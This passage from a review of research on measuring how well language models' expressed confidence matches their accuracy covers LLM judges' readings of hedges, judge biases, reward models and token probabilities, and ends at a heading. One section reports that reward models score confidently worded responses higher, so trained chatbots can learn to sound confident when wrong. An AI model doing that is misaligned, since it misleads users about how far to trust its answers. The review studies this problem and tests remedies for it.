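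The actual judge did better than that for medium and high assertiveness, with correlations of about 0.4. Among the least assertive texts, its correlation was 0.048, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Some decline is expected in all three groups, because texts within a group differ less and random variation in the ratings matters more, but only this group's correlation fell to near zero. This group also has the most hedging, so it is where an evaluator would most want the judge to distinguish slight doubt from serious doubt.

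The correlation of 0.054 between the judge's scores and internal certainty needs careful interpretation because the study's measure of internal certainty is closer to an estimate of accuracy than to intrinsic confidence. GPT-4 stated a number for its certainty, and the researchers rescaled it with Platt's method, which fits an S-shaped curve so that the numbers match how often the classifications are right. The study did not measure certainty by token probability or sampling consistency.

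The rewriting also weakened the relationship, because each explanation appeared in three versions with very different wording but the same internal certainty. Much of the variation in wording therefore had nothing to do with certainty. In a separate comparison without deliberately strengthened or weakened versions, the Spearman correlation between the judge's scores and internal certainty was 0.3. That is still low, but a better guide than 0.054 to how the model's own wording relates to its certainty.

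### Why correlation can hide a constant error

Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly studied the direction of differences in assertiveness, not its level. A model whose assertiveness rose and fell with its certainty could still be, in their words, "excessively bombastic or timid" on average. Using correlation to test a judge has the same limitation.

A judge model's readings can correlate perfectly with human readings and still lead it to rank two models' calibration in the wrong order. Suppose the judge reads every hedge exactly 0.15 lower than people do, so that "probably" is 0.55 instead of 0.70 and "almost certain" is 0.80 instead of 0.95. The correlation is then 1. Suppose also that one model is right in 70 of 100 answers containing "probably", and another in 55 of 100. By the human reading, the first model is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident by 15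 percentage points. The judge would instead rate the second as perfectly calibrated and the first as underconfident by 15 points.

This constant error would leave AUROC unchanged, but it matters for calibration and faithfulness, which compare the score itself with another number.

Several studies report a mean squared error beside the correlation, which looks like a check on the level. But MetaFaith, Ghafouri and colleagues, and Liu and Cohan all compare the judge with the 800 texts, and the latter two describe their errors as standardized. Standardizing usually means subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation, which removes any constant error before the comparison begins. If both the judge's scores $z^J$ and the human ratings $z^H$ are standardized in this way, then

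$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(z^J_i - z^H_i\right)^2 = 1 + 1 - 2r = 2(1-r)$$

because the squares of each set average 1 and the products average $r$, the Pearson correlation. With GPT-5's correlation of 0.554 the formula gives 0.89, and with Gemini 2.0 Flash's 0.680 it gives 0.64. Those are exactly the errors that Liu and Cohan report for the two judges, so for them the error adds nothing to the correlation.

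An error calculated on the original scores does include the level. With $J$ for the judge's scores and $H$ for the human ratings,

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(J_i - H_i)^2 = (\bar{J} - \bar{H})^2 + \text{Var}(J - H)$$

Mean squared error is the square of the constant error plus the variance of the error from text to text. The errors Gani and colleagues report appear to be mean squared errors. Their square roots give a typical error of about 0.14 on short answers and 0.19 on longer texts, on a scale from 0 to 1. The study doesn't show how much of this error is constant, which matters because averaging over many answers reduces random error but not constant error.

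### A larger test with varied hedges

Tao and colleagues objected that a survey of 18 phrases covers too little of the language people use to express doubt. To build a broader test set, they gave 200 SimpleQA questions and the correct answers to four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. For each question, the models wrote sentences stating the answer at four levels of confidence, from high to lowest, and a fifth group of sentences declining to answer. The researchers sampled 10,000 of the resulting 40,000 sentences.

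Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, rated how confident each sentence sounded from 0 to 100. Their instructions were to ignore whether the answer was correct and to consider only word choice and tone. Each sentence received five ratings, for a total of 50,000, and the researchers then filtered them in three steps:

1. They identified reliable workers, meaning those who consistently gave refusals a score of 0.
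2. For each intended level of confidence, they took the average of the reliable workers' ratings and kept only ratings within one standard deviation of it. This left 12,762 ratings.
3. They kept only the sentences with at least three remaining ratings and averaged those. This left 1,622 sentences.

The filter removes careless ratings, but it also removes real disagreement. If two readers understand "I have the impression" very differently, at least one of their ratings is likely to fall outside the accepted range, and the filter may drop the sentence. The accepted range also depends on the writing model's target level, so the surviving ratings tend to agree with that target. A judge's score on this test therefore reflects its performance on the 16% of sentences that people read similarly and as expected.

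Even on these sentences, GPT-5's ratings were often far from the human ratings. With Yona and colleagues' prompt, its mean squared error was 278, a typical error of about 17 points out of 100. A simpler prompt, which asked for a score from 0 to 100 based only on the confidence in the sentence's tone, reduced this to 183, or about 14 points. GPT-5-mini did nearly as well as GPT-5 with the simpler prompt, at 192, but much worse with the longer one, at 385.

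Some of the gap between the prompts may come from refusals. The test set includes 11 sentences from the group that declined to answer. If GPT-5 gave these 100, as Yona and colleagues' prompt requires, and people gave them about 0, each would have a squared error of 10,000. The 11 sentences would then add about 68 to the average squared error over 1,622 sentences, most of the 95-point difference between the prompts. The simpler prompt also matched the annotators' instructions more closely, so its lower error doesn't prove it is better for other purposes.

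Tao and colleagues also tested their mapper, a small model they built to turn wording into confidence scores. It consists of DistilRoBERTa, a compact language model from 2019, with one added layer that outputs the score. Its mean squared error was 51, which means a typical error of about 7 points. Scoring a full run of SimpleQA with GPT-5 and Yona and colleagues' prompt cost about $3 and took more than ten minutes, while the mapper took just over a second on a local machine.

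The comparison with GPT-5 is not entirely fair, however, because the mapper could learn how these particular workers used the scale, including any tendency to rate high or low, while GPT-5 had only a prompt. The mapper was trained on sentences that the researchers had dropped from the test set for having fewer than three accepted ratings. The same models had written those sentences, the same pool of workers had rated them, and the ratings had passed through the same process. A second version, trained on the sentences' intended levels instead of human ratings, had an error of 85, or about 9 points, but the filter had already favored sentences that people read as intended.

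The result still suggests a practical way to correct constant error. An evaluator can collect a few hundred human ratings of the same texts, measure how far the judge's average differs from the human average, and adjust the judge's ratings by that difference. This would not fix a judge that ranks texts in the wrong order.

### When readers disagree

All of these tests compare the judge with an average or median reader, but readers differ, and they differ more on some phrases than others. In the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey, at least half of respondents put "about even" at exactly 0.50, while the middle half of answers for "we believe" ran from 0.65 to 0.85. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that 30% and 70% could both be reasonable readings of "I believe the answer is apple".

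So the same answers can be well calibrated for one reader and not for another. Suppose a model is right in 70% of the answers where it writes "probably". Someone who reads the word as 0.60 will find the model too cautious by 10 percentage points, and someone who reads it as 0.75 will find it overconfident by 5. Both readings fall within the middle half of the survey responses. A judge that scores "probably" at 0.68 can represent the average of these readers, but its score doesn't show how widely they differ.

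In *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose scoring a statement with a distribution of readings instead of a single number. They use the Beta distribution, which covers values from 0 to 1 and has two parameters, $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Its mean, $\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)$, is the average reading. The sum $\alpha+\beta$, which they call the concentration, shows how strongly readers agree. For example, a statement with $\alpha=7$ and $\beta=3$ has a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of about 0.14, while one with $\alpha=70$ and $\beta=30$ has the same mean but a standard deviation of about 0.05. If a judge returned only 0.7 for both, its scores would not show that readers agree more about the second statement.

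The distribution can also change how much a mistake counts. Yeh and colleagues add 1 to $\alpha$ if the answer is correct or to $\beta$ if it is wrong, measure how far this shifts the distribution, and multiply the result by the concentration. In one comparison, wrong answers with an average reading of 0.81 and strong agreement received a penalty of 2.93, while those with an average reading of 0.66 and little agreement received 0.49. Agreement explains only part of this gap, since the confidence levels differ too. But the principle is reasonable, because a wrong answer that nearly everyone takes as confident will mislead more people.

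Estimating such a distribution properly requires many human ratings of each statement, which are expensive. When Yeh and colleagues built their collection of hedges and matching distributions, they used several language models as readers and had each one score every statement three times. The spread of those scores shows how much readings vary between judge models and between repeated scores from the same model, but human readings may vary more or less.

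## What else in a response changes the judge's reading

The same judge can score "probably" differently in two responses for reasons other than the hedge. Researchers look for these reasons by changing one feature of a text and keeping the rest fixed. The judge's knowledge of the subject affects how it reads a hedge, and hedges also affect how judges mark correctness and quality.

### Whether the judge agrees with the claim

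Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, tested whether models read the same hedge differently in true and false statements. They wrote 60 statements from 30 easy trivia questions, using correct answers for the true statements and incorrect answers for the false ones. They attributed each statement to an invented speaker, using one of 14 hedges, as in "Maria believes it is likely that the capital city of Peru is Lima." Ten language models and a group of people estimated how probable the speaker thought the statement was. The answer depends only on the hedge, so the estimate should be the same if the sentence names Cusco instead of Lima.

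On a scale from 0 to 100, the six models that best matched human readings gave estimates averaging 7.0 points lower for false statements than for true ones. People showed a much smaller difference. On 400 more statements from school science questions, nine of the ten models showed a significant gap, ranging from 5.9 to 17.3 points.

The gap depends heavily on the hedge. It was 49.5 points for "possible" but about 5.7 for "uncertain". If the 49.5 is an average over the same six models, the other 13 hedges average less than 4 points. Models may rely more on their own knowledge when interpreting "possible" because its meaning is so loose. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models to put numbers on 11 probability words with no claim attached. The models disagreed most about "possible", which they put at 51% on average, compared with 37% in human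 studies.

Even a small gap can distort an evaluation. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, writes "probably" every time, and gets 50 right. A judge that scores only the hedge gives every answer 0.70, so the AUROC is 0.5, which correctly shows that the wording doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. Now suppose the judge can identify every correct answer and, with the 7-point gap, scores correct answers 0.735 and incorrect ones 0.665. The AUROC rises to 1, and the improvement is wrongly credited to the answering model's wording when it came from the judge. The effect would be weaker in practice because real scores also vary for other reasons, and weaker still if the judge made some of the same mistakes as the answering model.

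All ten models date from 2024 or earlier, and the evidence on newer ones is indirect. Petridis and colleagues included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, but they tested words without claims, so their results can't show whether these models have a bias about claims. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *From 'May' to 'Is'*. They asked recent models to rewrite scientific findings, used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether each rewrite sounded more or less certain than the original, and measured how far models supported or opposed each finding. Support had no meaningful correlation with the change in certainty (about −0.1). However, the study tested how models write, not how they read hedges. The judge also compared two versions of the same finding, so any bias it had for or against that finding would mostly cancel out. It is therefore unclear whether current judges still have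 the bias found in the older models.

### Hedges and marks for correctness

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tests the opposite effect, whether a hedge changes the judge's verdict on the claim. The researchers took 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Bing chatbot had given to factual questions. GPT-4o then added a hedge such as "I'm not sure" to one copy of each answer and a phrase such as "I am confident" to another. Five judges received the question, a reference answer and one version of the response, and answered "Yes" or "No" to whether the response was correct. Neither kind of phrase changes the answer, so the verdict should stay the same.

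The table shows the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge accepted as correct. People had marked 844 of them correct and 156 incorrect.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, confident | Correct, hedged | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0 | 90.1 | 47.8 | 53.2 | 12.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8 | 94.4 | 91.8 | 32.1 | 23.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6 | 77.9 | 77.4 | 14.7 | 10.2 |
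| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.7 | 91.4 | 88.5 | 13.5 | 11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 92.7 | 91.2 | 73.7 | 17.9 | 11.4 |

The paper describes GPT-4 Turbo as an exception that favored answers with added phrases, but that judge's results for correct and incorrect answers appear to be swapped in the main table. The row above follows the appendix, which breaks the results down by question set. With that correction, all five judges accepted fewer hedged answers than plain ones, whether or not the answers were correct. Expressions of confidence also lowered the acceptance rate for correct answers, though usually by less than hedging did.

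This matters for calibration because evaluators often use a judge to decide which answers are correct. Suppose a model writes "probably" in 100 answers to express 70% confidence, and 70 are right, so it is perfectly calibrated. At GPT-4o's rates in the table, the judge would accept about 52 of the 70 correct answers and 3 of the 30 incorrect ones, for an apparent accuracy of 55%. Without the hedges, it would accept about 70 answers. The hedges would make a calibrated model look overconfident by 15 percentage points.

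Some of the added phrases did more than hedge, and a strict grader could reasonably reject an answer that includes one of them. "I cannot provide a definitive answer" made up about 10% of the added phrases, "seems unlikely" 7% and "I don't know" 4%. But people who marked a sample of 100 answers barely reacted to the phrases. They were 87.3% accurate on the plain and confident versions and 87.0% on the hedged one, while GPT-4o's overall accuracy on GPT-4's answers fell from about 91% to 76%. The human sample is too small to rule out an effect of a few points, and different people marked each version, but an effect as large as GPT-4o's would probably have shown up.

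The bias also affects comparisons between responses. In a second test, the judge had to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to each of 823 instructions. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when neither response had an added phrase, and 88.3% when only the correct one had a hedge. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly worse than guessing. Hedges could also reverse a ranking of models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's responses.

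Models that judge quality show a similar preference. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?*, Kharchenko, Roosta and colleagues (2025) simulated job interviews using 100 questions, each with a hedged and a confident answer of equivalent content. Seven models rated the answers on a five-point scale, over 20 interviews of ten questions for each style. Hedged answers averaged 2.610, 20% lower than the 3.276 for confident ones. (The abstract's 25.6% seems to express the same gap as a share of the lower score.) The study had no human raters, so it doesn't show whether a human interviewer would react the same way. The models were also smaller than the leading ones of the time.

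None of these judges had to rate calibration. A calibration judge might reasonably mark down "I'm not sure, but it was 1961" because the hedge understates how likely the answer is to be right, but a judge of correctness would be wrong to mark it down for that reason. An evaluator who asks for one overall score can't tell which kind of deduction the judge made.

### Reward models and stated numbers

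A reward model scores responses during the training of another model. Developers usually train it on pairs of responses in which people have marked the one they prefer, then train a chatbot to produce responses that score well. If the reward model gives confident wording higher scores, the chatbot can learn to sound confident even when it is wrong.

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether stated confidence changes the scores that reward models give. The researchers made two copies of each response and added a random confidence number to each, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other, with an instruction explaining the scale. The reward models consistently scored the copy with the high number higher, whether people had preferred or rejected the original response. When the researchers put low numbers on the preferred responses and high numbers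 on the rejected ones, the models scored the rejected response higher much more often than before. These results concern stated numbers and don't show how the same models would treat "probably" or "I think".

The researchers tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model on copies of the same response, so that it learns to favor a high number on a preferred response and a low number on a rejected one. The other leaves the reward model alone and removes the number before scoring. It then adjusts the score using

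$$r = \hat{r} + w\,(\hat{r} - \bar{r})(s - 0.5)$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the score without the number, $\bar{r}$ is a running average of recent scores, $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1, and $w$ is a weight, set to 2. Suppose the running average is 1. A response that scores 1.5 rises to 1.9 if it states 90% confidence and drops to 1.1 if it states 10%. For a response that scores 0.5, 90% confidence lowers the score to 0.1 and 10% raises it to 0.9. High confidence therefore pays off only when the response is better than average.

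Both methods improved calibration compared with ordinary training. For Llama 3 8B on school mathematics problems, retraining the reward model cut the ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised accuracy by 2.73. Both methods rely on estimates of what people prefer rather than on correct answers, so a persuasive wrong answer could still earn a reward for high confidence.

### Length, detail and tone

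The evidence on other features of a text is less direct. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) draws on linguistics to list four features that affect how people interpret a claim:

- its form, such as a direct assertion or a presupposition
- the evidence it cites
- its certainty
- its register, meaning how formal or casual it is

Wording other than hedges can also affect how certain a response sounds. "Census records put his birth in 1961" cites a source, while "Obama, who was born in 1961, grew up in Hawaii" takes the year for granted. Neither contains a hedge, but readers could take either as more or less certain than a plain "It was 1961".

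Length is hard to separate from certainty, because deleting "may" or "the results suggest that" makes a sentence both shorter and more certain. In their study of rewriting, Belem and colleagues (2026) adjusted for length statistically and compared texts of similar length. They found that differences in length did not fully explain why the judge rated the rewrites as more certain. Length could still explain part of the effect, and they did not pad or trim texts while leaving the hedges unchanged.

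In the same study, an authoritative tone may have made rewritten findings seem more certain to the judge. When the models rewrote findings as *New York Times* reporting, the judge rated 49.6% of Claude Haiku 4.5's versions as more certain than the original, compared with 23.2% of GPT-5.4-nano's. Claude tended to use phrases such as "Scientists have" and verbs such as "discovered", while GPT-5.4-nano mostly kept the researchers' own "We find". But the news versions often dropped hedges too, so the comparison can't separate the effect of tone from the effect of removing hedges.

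The survey by Ghafouri and colleagues is a cleaner test of tone because its texts were similar in length, and both human and judge ratings still rose with assertiveness. But the rewrites changed hedges, verbs and style together, so the rise can't be attributed to any one of them.

In the interview study, hedging affected how the judges described other qualities of an answer. Complaints about missing detail appeared in 60 of 66 interviews about hedged answers and in 53 of 66 about confident ones, although the content was equivalent. With Llama 70B, praise for clarity appeared in 8 of 11 interviews about confident answers and in none of the 11 about hedged ones. A judge's written reasons may therefore cite clarity or detail when the answers differ only by a few uses of "I think".

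### Prompts that try to remove the bias

The simplest remedy is a better prompt. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* tested two with Llama 3 70B. One added a warning that "the epistemic markers in the output may be deceiving" (epistemic markers are words that express certainty or doubt). The other asked the judge to reason step by step before giving its verdict. The table shows how often the judge accepted a correct answer and how often it chose the correct response from a pair.

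| Prompt | Single answer, plain | Single answer, hedged | Pair, neither hedged | Pair, only the correct one hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.8 | 91.8 | 88.5 | 72.0 |
| With warning | 93.6 | 89.3 | 88.3 | 74.1 |
| With reasoning | 93.6 | 80.0 | 94.8 | 87.1 |

The paper concludes that both prompts made the judge more robust, but that is true only for pairs of answers. For single answers, the penalty for hedging a correct answer grew from 3.0 percentage points to 4.3 with the warning and 13.6 with reasoning. The wording of the warning may partly explain this, since a judge could take "deceiving" as a reason to distrust hedged answers. Kharchenko and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the bias in their interviews. Some models improved significantly, while others kept their bias or became more biased.

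Researchers often instruct the judge not to use outside knowledge of the subject. Yona and colleagues' prompt restricts the judge to the provided answer, and Tao and colleagues asked for a rating of tone alone. Neither study compared readings of true and false claims with and without the instruction, so how much it helps is unknown. The 2024 experiment on belief gives some reason to doubt that it does, because the question already asked for the speaker's view of the statement and the 7-point gap still appeared.

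Changing the task may work better than adding a warning. Belem and colleagues (2026) had their judge compare two versions of the same claim twice, reversing the order the second time. If the judge picked a different version each time, they counted the pair as a tie. This removes the advantage of appearing first and should reduce the effect of the judge's beliefs, since both versions make the same claim. But it shows only which version sounds more certain, not how certain either one sounds.

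### Several judges

Averaging the scores of several judges can't remove an error they share. If the judges have all learned that Lima is the capital of Peru, they will all tend to score the confidence expressed in "it is likely that the capital is Cusco" too low, and the average will be too low as well.

Petridis and colleagues found another shared error. Across their 19 models, readings of both positive words such as "likely" and negative ones such as "unlikely" were higher than human readings, so an average over these models would still be too high. When they asked the models to explain their numbers, each model's numbers became more consistent, but they varied more from one model to another. An evaluator who asks a single judge for explanations could therefore mistake its consistency for accuracy.

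### Hiding the claim

A more thorough remedy is to remove anything the judge could have an opinion about. An evaluator could hide the question and change "It was almost certainly 1962" to "It was almost certainly [YEAR]", or put the hedge into a statement that nobody can check. Yeh and colleagues used such statements when they built their collection of hedges, but did not test whether this reduced bias.

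The closest thing to a test of hiding the claim from the judge is in the 2024 study by Belem and colleagues, which also included 60 uncheckable statements, such as one about whether the speaker's boss has two pets. The researchers collected readings of these statements from 94 people, then scored each model response by the share of those people who had given the same number, to the nearest five points. On average, the models scored 4.3 percentage points lower on the trivia statements than on the uncheckable ones, while people scored only 0.9 points lower. Llama 3 70B's average reading of a hedge differed from the human average by 5.6 points on uncheckable statements and 13.7 on trivia. GPT-4 was an exception and came slightly closer to people on trivia. The two sets contain different statements, so this isn't a direct test, but it suggests that most of these models would read hedges better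 if the claim were hidden.

Hiding the claim removes information that matters even for reading tone. "The early 1960s" and "4 August 1961" express different degrees of confidence through their precision, and a placeholder removes that difference. Readers also interpret a hedge differently depending on who is speaking and how serious the event is, as Belem and colleagues (2024) acknowledge. A judge that sees only the hedge may therefore measure its usual meaning accurately but miss how readers would take it in a particular response.

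The bigger problem is that hiding the question and replacing the year prevents a judge from assessing calibration. It can no longer detect that "It was almost certainly 1962" is wrong about Obama's birth, and can report only that the response sounds about 95% sure. The knowledge that biases its reading of the hedge is also what it would need to determine whether the confidence is justified.

An evaluator can get around this by having one judge rate how confident the tone is with the claim hidden, and another mark the answer against a reference with the hedges removed. Leng and colleagues' second method does something similar when it removes the stated confidence score before scoring quality. The evaluator can then use both sets of results to calculate ECE and AUROC over many answers.

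## Expressed confidence compared with token probabilities

Even with a good reading of a response's tone, an evaluator needs a measure of the answering model's own confidence to compare it with. Token probabilities are an obvious source because the model already computes them as it writes. However, each probability describes a single token, and researchers have several methods for turning them into a score for a whole answer, which can give different scores for the same answer.

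### Turning token probabilities into a score

Suppose a model answers the question about Obama with "He was born in 1961", and each word is one token:

| Token | He | was | born | in | 1961 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.5 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.95 |

The *sequence probability* is the probability of producing exactly this answer, which is the product of the token probabilities:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)$$

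Here $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer, $L$ its number of tokens and $y_{<l}$ the tokens before token $l$. The sequence probability is 0.34. If the model had answered with only the token "1961", at the same probability of 0.95, the sequence probability would have been 0.95, although the model's confidence in the year is the same in both cases.

Most of the drop comes from "He", which has a probability of only 0.5 because the model might as easily have begun with "Obama". The word "in" loses some probability to "on", which would have introduced the full date. Neither alternative would change the year. Length also lowers the score, even when every token is likely. An answer whose tokens all have a probability of 0.95 scores 0.36 if it has 20 tokens and 0.006 if it has 100.

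*Perplexity* corrects for length by averaging the log probabilities:

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L} \log P(y_l \mid y_{<l}, x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 1 means certainty, and higher values mean less confidence. Its inverse is the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which gives a score from 0 to 1. For "He was born in 1961", the perplexity is 1.24 and the geometric mean is 0.81. Averaging can hide doubt about the one token that matters. If the year in a ten-token answer has a probability of 0.4 and every other token has a probability of 1.0, the sequence probability is 0.4 but the geometric mean is 0.91.

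*P(True)* avoids both problems by having the model judge its proposed answer in a separate prompt. The prompt contains the original question, the proposed answer, and the options (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model gives to "A". Since the score is always the probability of that one letter, "1961" and "He was born in 1961" should score about the same. However, P(True) measures how the model assesses an answer, which can differ from how likely the model is to produce it. A model could give "August 4, 1961" a P(True) of 0.95 and almost never write the date that way.

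### The case for stated numbers, and the reply

Interest in stated numbers grew because training on human feedback seemed to damage token probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that it generally worsened the calibration of Llama 2 70B's log probabilities. They then asked five chat models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, to write down a probability with each answer. Here is GPT-4's ECE on three sets of questions:

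| Source of confidence | TriviaQA | SciQ | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model probability, estimated from samples | 0.078 | 0.219 | 0.445 |
| One guess with a stated number | 0.024 | 0.201 | 0.350 |
| Four guesses with stated numbers | 0.041 | 0.056 | 0.198 |
| One guess with a phrase such as "Likely" | 0.051 | 0.148 | 0.241 |

In this study, GPT-4's stated numbers cut ECE by 47% to 74% when the prompt asked for four guesses, but by only 8% on SciQ when it asked for one. The study is often cited for a reduction of about half, which for GPT-4 describes the four-guess results. The phrases, converted to numbers using the values people gave them in the Fagen-Ulmschneider survey, also did better than the model probabilities on all three datasets.

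However, Tian and colleagues estimated the "model probability" in this study by sampling ten answers and taking the share that agreed with the most common one, because most of the services didn't provide token probabilities. They found that stated numbers were better calibrated than this agreement rate, but stated numbers may not be better calibrated than probabilities read directly from the tokens.

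In *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities predicted correctness better than the confidence models expressed in words. They told four models to write "certain" or "uncertain" after each answer. They also classed an answer as confident if its perplexity, which is calculated from token probabilities, was below a cutoff. They scored each method by the share of answers that were either confident and right or unconfident and wrong. On questions from Google searches, the perplexity rule scored 67% for ChatGPT, and the model's stated confidence scored 53%. For Llama 2 7B, the scores were 73% and 45%.

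The comparison makes token probabilities look better than they are. Llama 2 answered only 30% of the questions correctly, so a rule that called every answer uncertain would have matched correctness 70% of the time. The perplexity rule came close to this, marking 88% of the answers uncertain. For ChatGPT, the always-uncertain rule would have scored 58%, so the 67% does reflect real information. Ni and colleagues also used questions with known answers to choose each perplexity cutoff, but made no such adjustment for the models' stated confidence. The best cutoff varied considerably between datasets.

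Rescaling only one measure can also skew comparisons of expected calibration error (ECE). In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), stated confidence had an ECE of 0.16 to 0.27 across four models, compared with 0.03 to 0.11 for token probabilities. But the researchers had rescaled only the token probabilities, using questions with known answers. When they also rescaled stated confidence, by a different method, its ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.032.

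AUROC gives a fairer comparison, because rescaling the scores doesn't affect it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, on multiple-choice questions that they answered without reasoning first. In these models, token probabilities predicted which answers were right better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

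### The prompt can decide which score wins

Some of the disagreement between studies may come from differences in the text placed before an answer when its token probabilities are measured. A token probability depends on all the text before the token, including the instructions. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested how much this matters by changing only the text before each answer, while keeping the answer, its stated confidence and its correctness fixed.

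They did this for five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on four question sets, making 20 combinations. One prompt contained just the question and the word "Answer:". The other was the prompt that had originally produced the answer, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. The averages were:

| Score | Mean confidence | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token score after the bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.309 |
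| Token score after the original prompt | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.308 |
| Stated number | not given | 0.702 | 0.433 |

A likely reason for the change from 0.149 to 0.732 is that a chat model tends to answer a bare question in a full sentence, which makes a short name or date an improbable way to begin. This would explain why most of the shift in AUROC appeared when Kim and Kang added an instruction to give only a short answer. Length doesn't explain the change, because the token score is the geometric mean described above.

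The ECEs are nearly equal even though the token score erred in opposite directions after the two prompts. It was on average lower than the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 combinations after the bare question, and higher in all 20 after the original prompt. Stated numbers had a higher AUROC than the token score measured after the bare question, but a lower AUROC than the one measured after the original prompt. Changing the prompt clearly reversed which score had the better AUROC in 8 of the 20 combinations, and the same was true for ECE.

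The original prompt is the natural choice for an evaluator who wants to know how confident a model was in its answer. With that prompt, token probabilities were modestly better than expressed confidence at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. But the prompt can change the conclusion, so a report that gives an answer's token probability without the full prompt is incomplete.

### Do the two agree on individual answers?

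Faithfulness depends on whether the two scores agree, whereas the comparisons so far measure which score better predicts correct answers. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) tested this agreement in *Confidence Under the Hood*, using five sets of multiple-choice questions. They took the probability of the letter each model chose, rescaled so that the probabilities of the options added up to 1. They then showed the model its answer, described as coming from "a language model", and asked it to pick one of six phrases from "Very Certain" to "Very Uncertain".

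The table shows the range of Spearman correlations across the five sets.

| Model | Correlation between phrase and token probability |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| GPT-3, trained on instructions and human feedback | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| GPT-3, trained on instructions | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Zephyr 7B | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

Even GPT-4's correlations are moderate, and those of the original GPT-3 and the small open models are close to zero. But a response's wording can be reasonable even when it doesn't match the token probability. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "School" with a probability of 0.99, but its stated certainty was scored at only 0.20. Both values are reasonable, because "School" is plainly the best option but GPT-4 can't know where a stranger met a friend. The token probability measured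 the choice between the options, while the stated certainty may have described the chance that the answer was true.

Ni and colleagues found weaker correlations, from 0.13 to 0.38, between the words "certain" and "uncertain" and perplexity. Having only two labels limits how high the correlation can be. ChatGPT wrote "uncertain" after 21% of its answers to the search questions, and even if those had been the 21% with the highest perplexity, the correlation would have been only about 0.70. It was actually 0.22, though it rose to 0.95 when the researchers sorted the answers by perplexity into ten groups and compared the group averages. ChatGPT's words therefore reflected its token probabilities as a broad trend but were a poor guide to any one answer, and a judge usually has only one answer to rate.

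Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4o and GPT-4 Turbo for a confidence score from 0 to 100. On questions about whether an argument was logically valid, both models gave 100 every time, although they were right only 62% and 66% of the time. Because the scores never varied, they couldn't correlate with token probability. On questions about causes, GPT-4o's answers with a stated score of at least 95 had a median token probability of 0.9770, compared with 0.9999 for the rest. That would mean the model stated more confidence where its token probability was lower. The paper doesn't discuss this, and the two figures may be in the wrong order, so it is safest to conclude only that the relationship was weak.

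Stated confidence may follow token probabilities so loosely because it partly measures something else. To test one possibility, Kumaran later gave each model a choice between showing its answer to a user and replacing it with "I don't know". Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. Token probabilities predicted both about equally well.

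Kumaran then statistically removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models that didn't reason first, what remained still predicted whether a model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but not whether the answer was right (median 0.49). Stated confidence may therefore be a better guide to a model's commitment to its answer than to the answer's accuracy.

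### Reasoning models

Token probabilities lose much of their advantage when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose a model works through Obama's biography, writes "so the year must be 1961" and then gives its final answer. By then, "1961" has a probability close to 1, even if the reasoning could easily have led to 1962. The uncertainty was in the earlier steps, so the final token's probability doesn't reflect it.

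Kumaran's results fit this explanation. He had token probabilities for seven combinations of a reasoning model (Gemini 3 Flash or Qwen 3 235B) and a question set. Stated confidence had a higher AUROC than token probabilities in four of them. With so few cases, this is closer to a tie than a reversal, but it contrasts with the clear lead token probabilities had in the other models.

Token probabilities can still work better than stated confidence when false alarms must be rare. *Reasoning's Razor* (2025) tested models that classify text as unsafe or hallucinated, using a threshold that wrongly flagged only 1% of harmless cases. With stated confidence, the models identified 15.5% of the real cases when they used reasoning and 10% when they didn't. Scores from token probabilities remained more effective.

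### The coarseness of stated numbers

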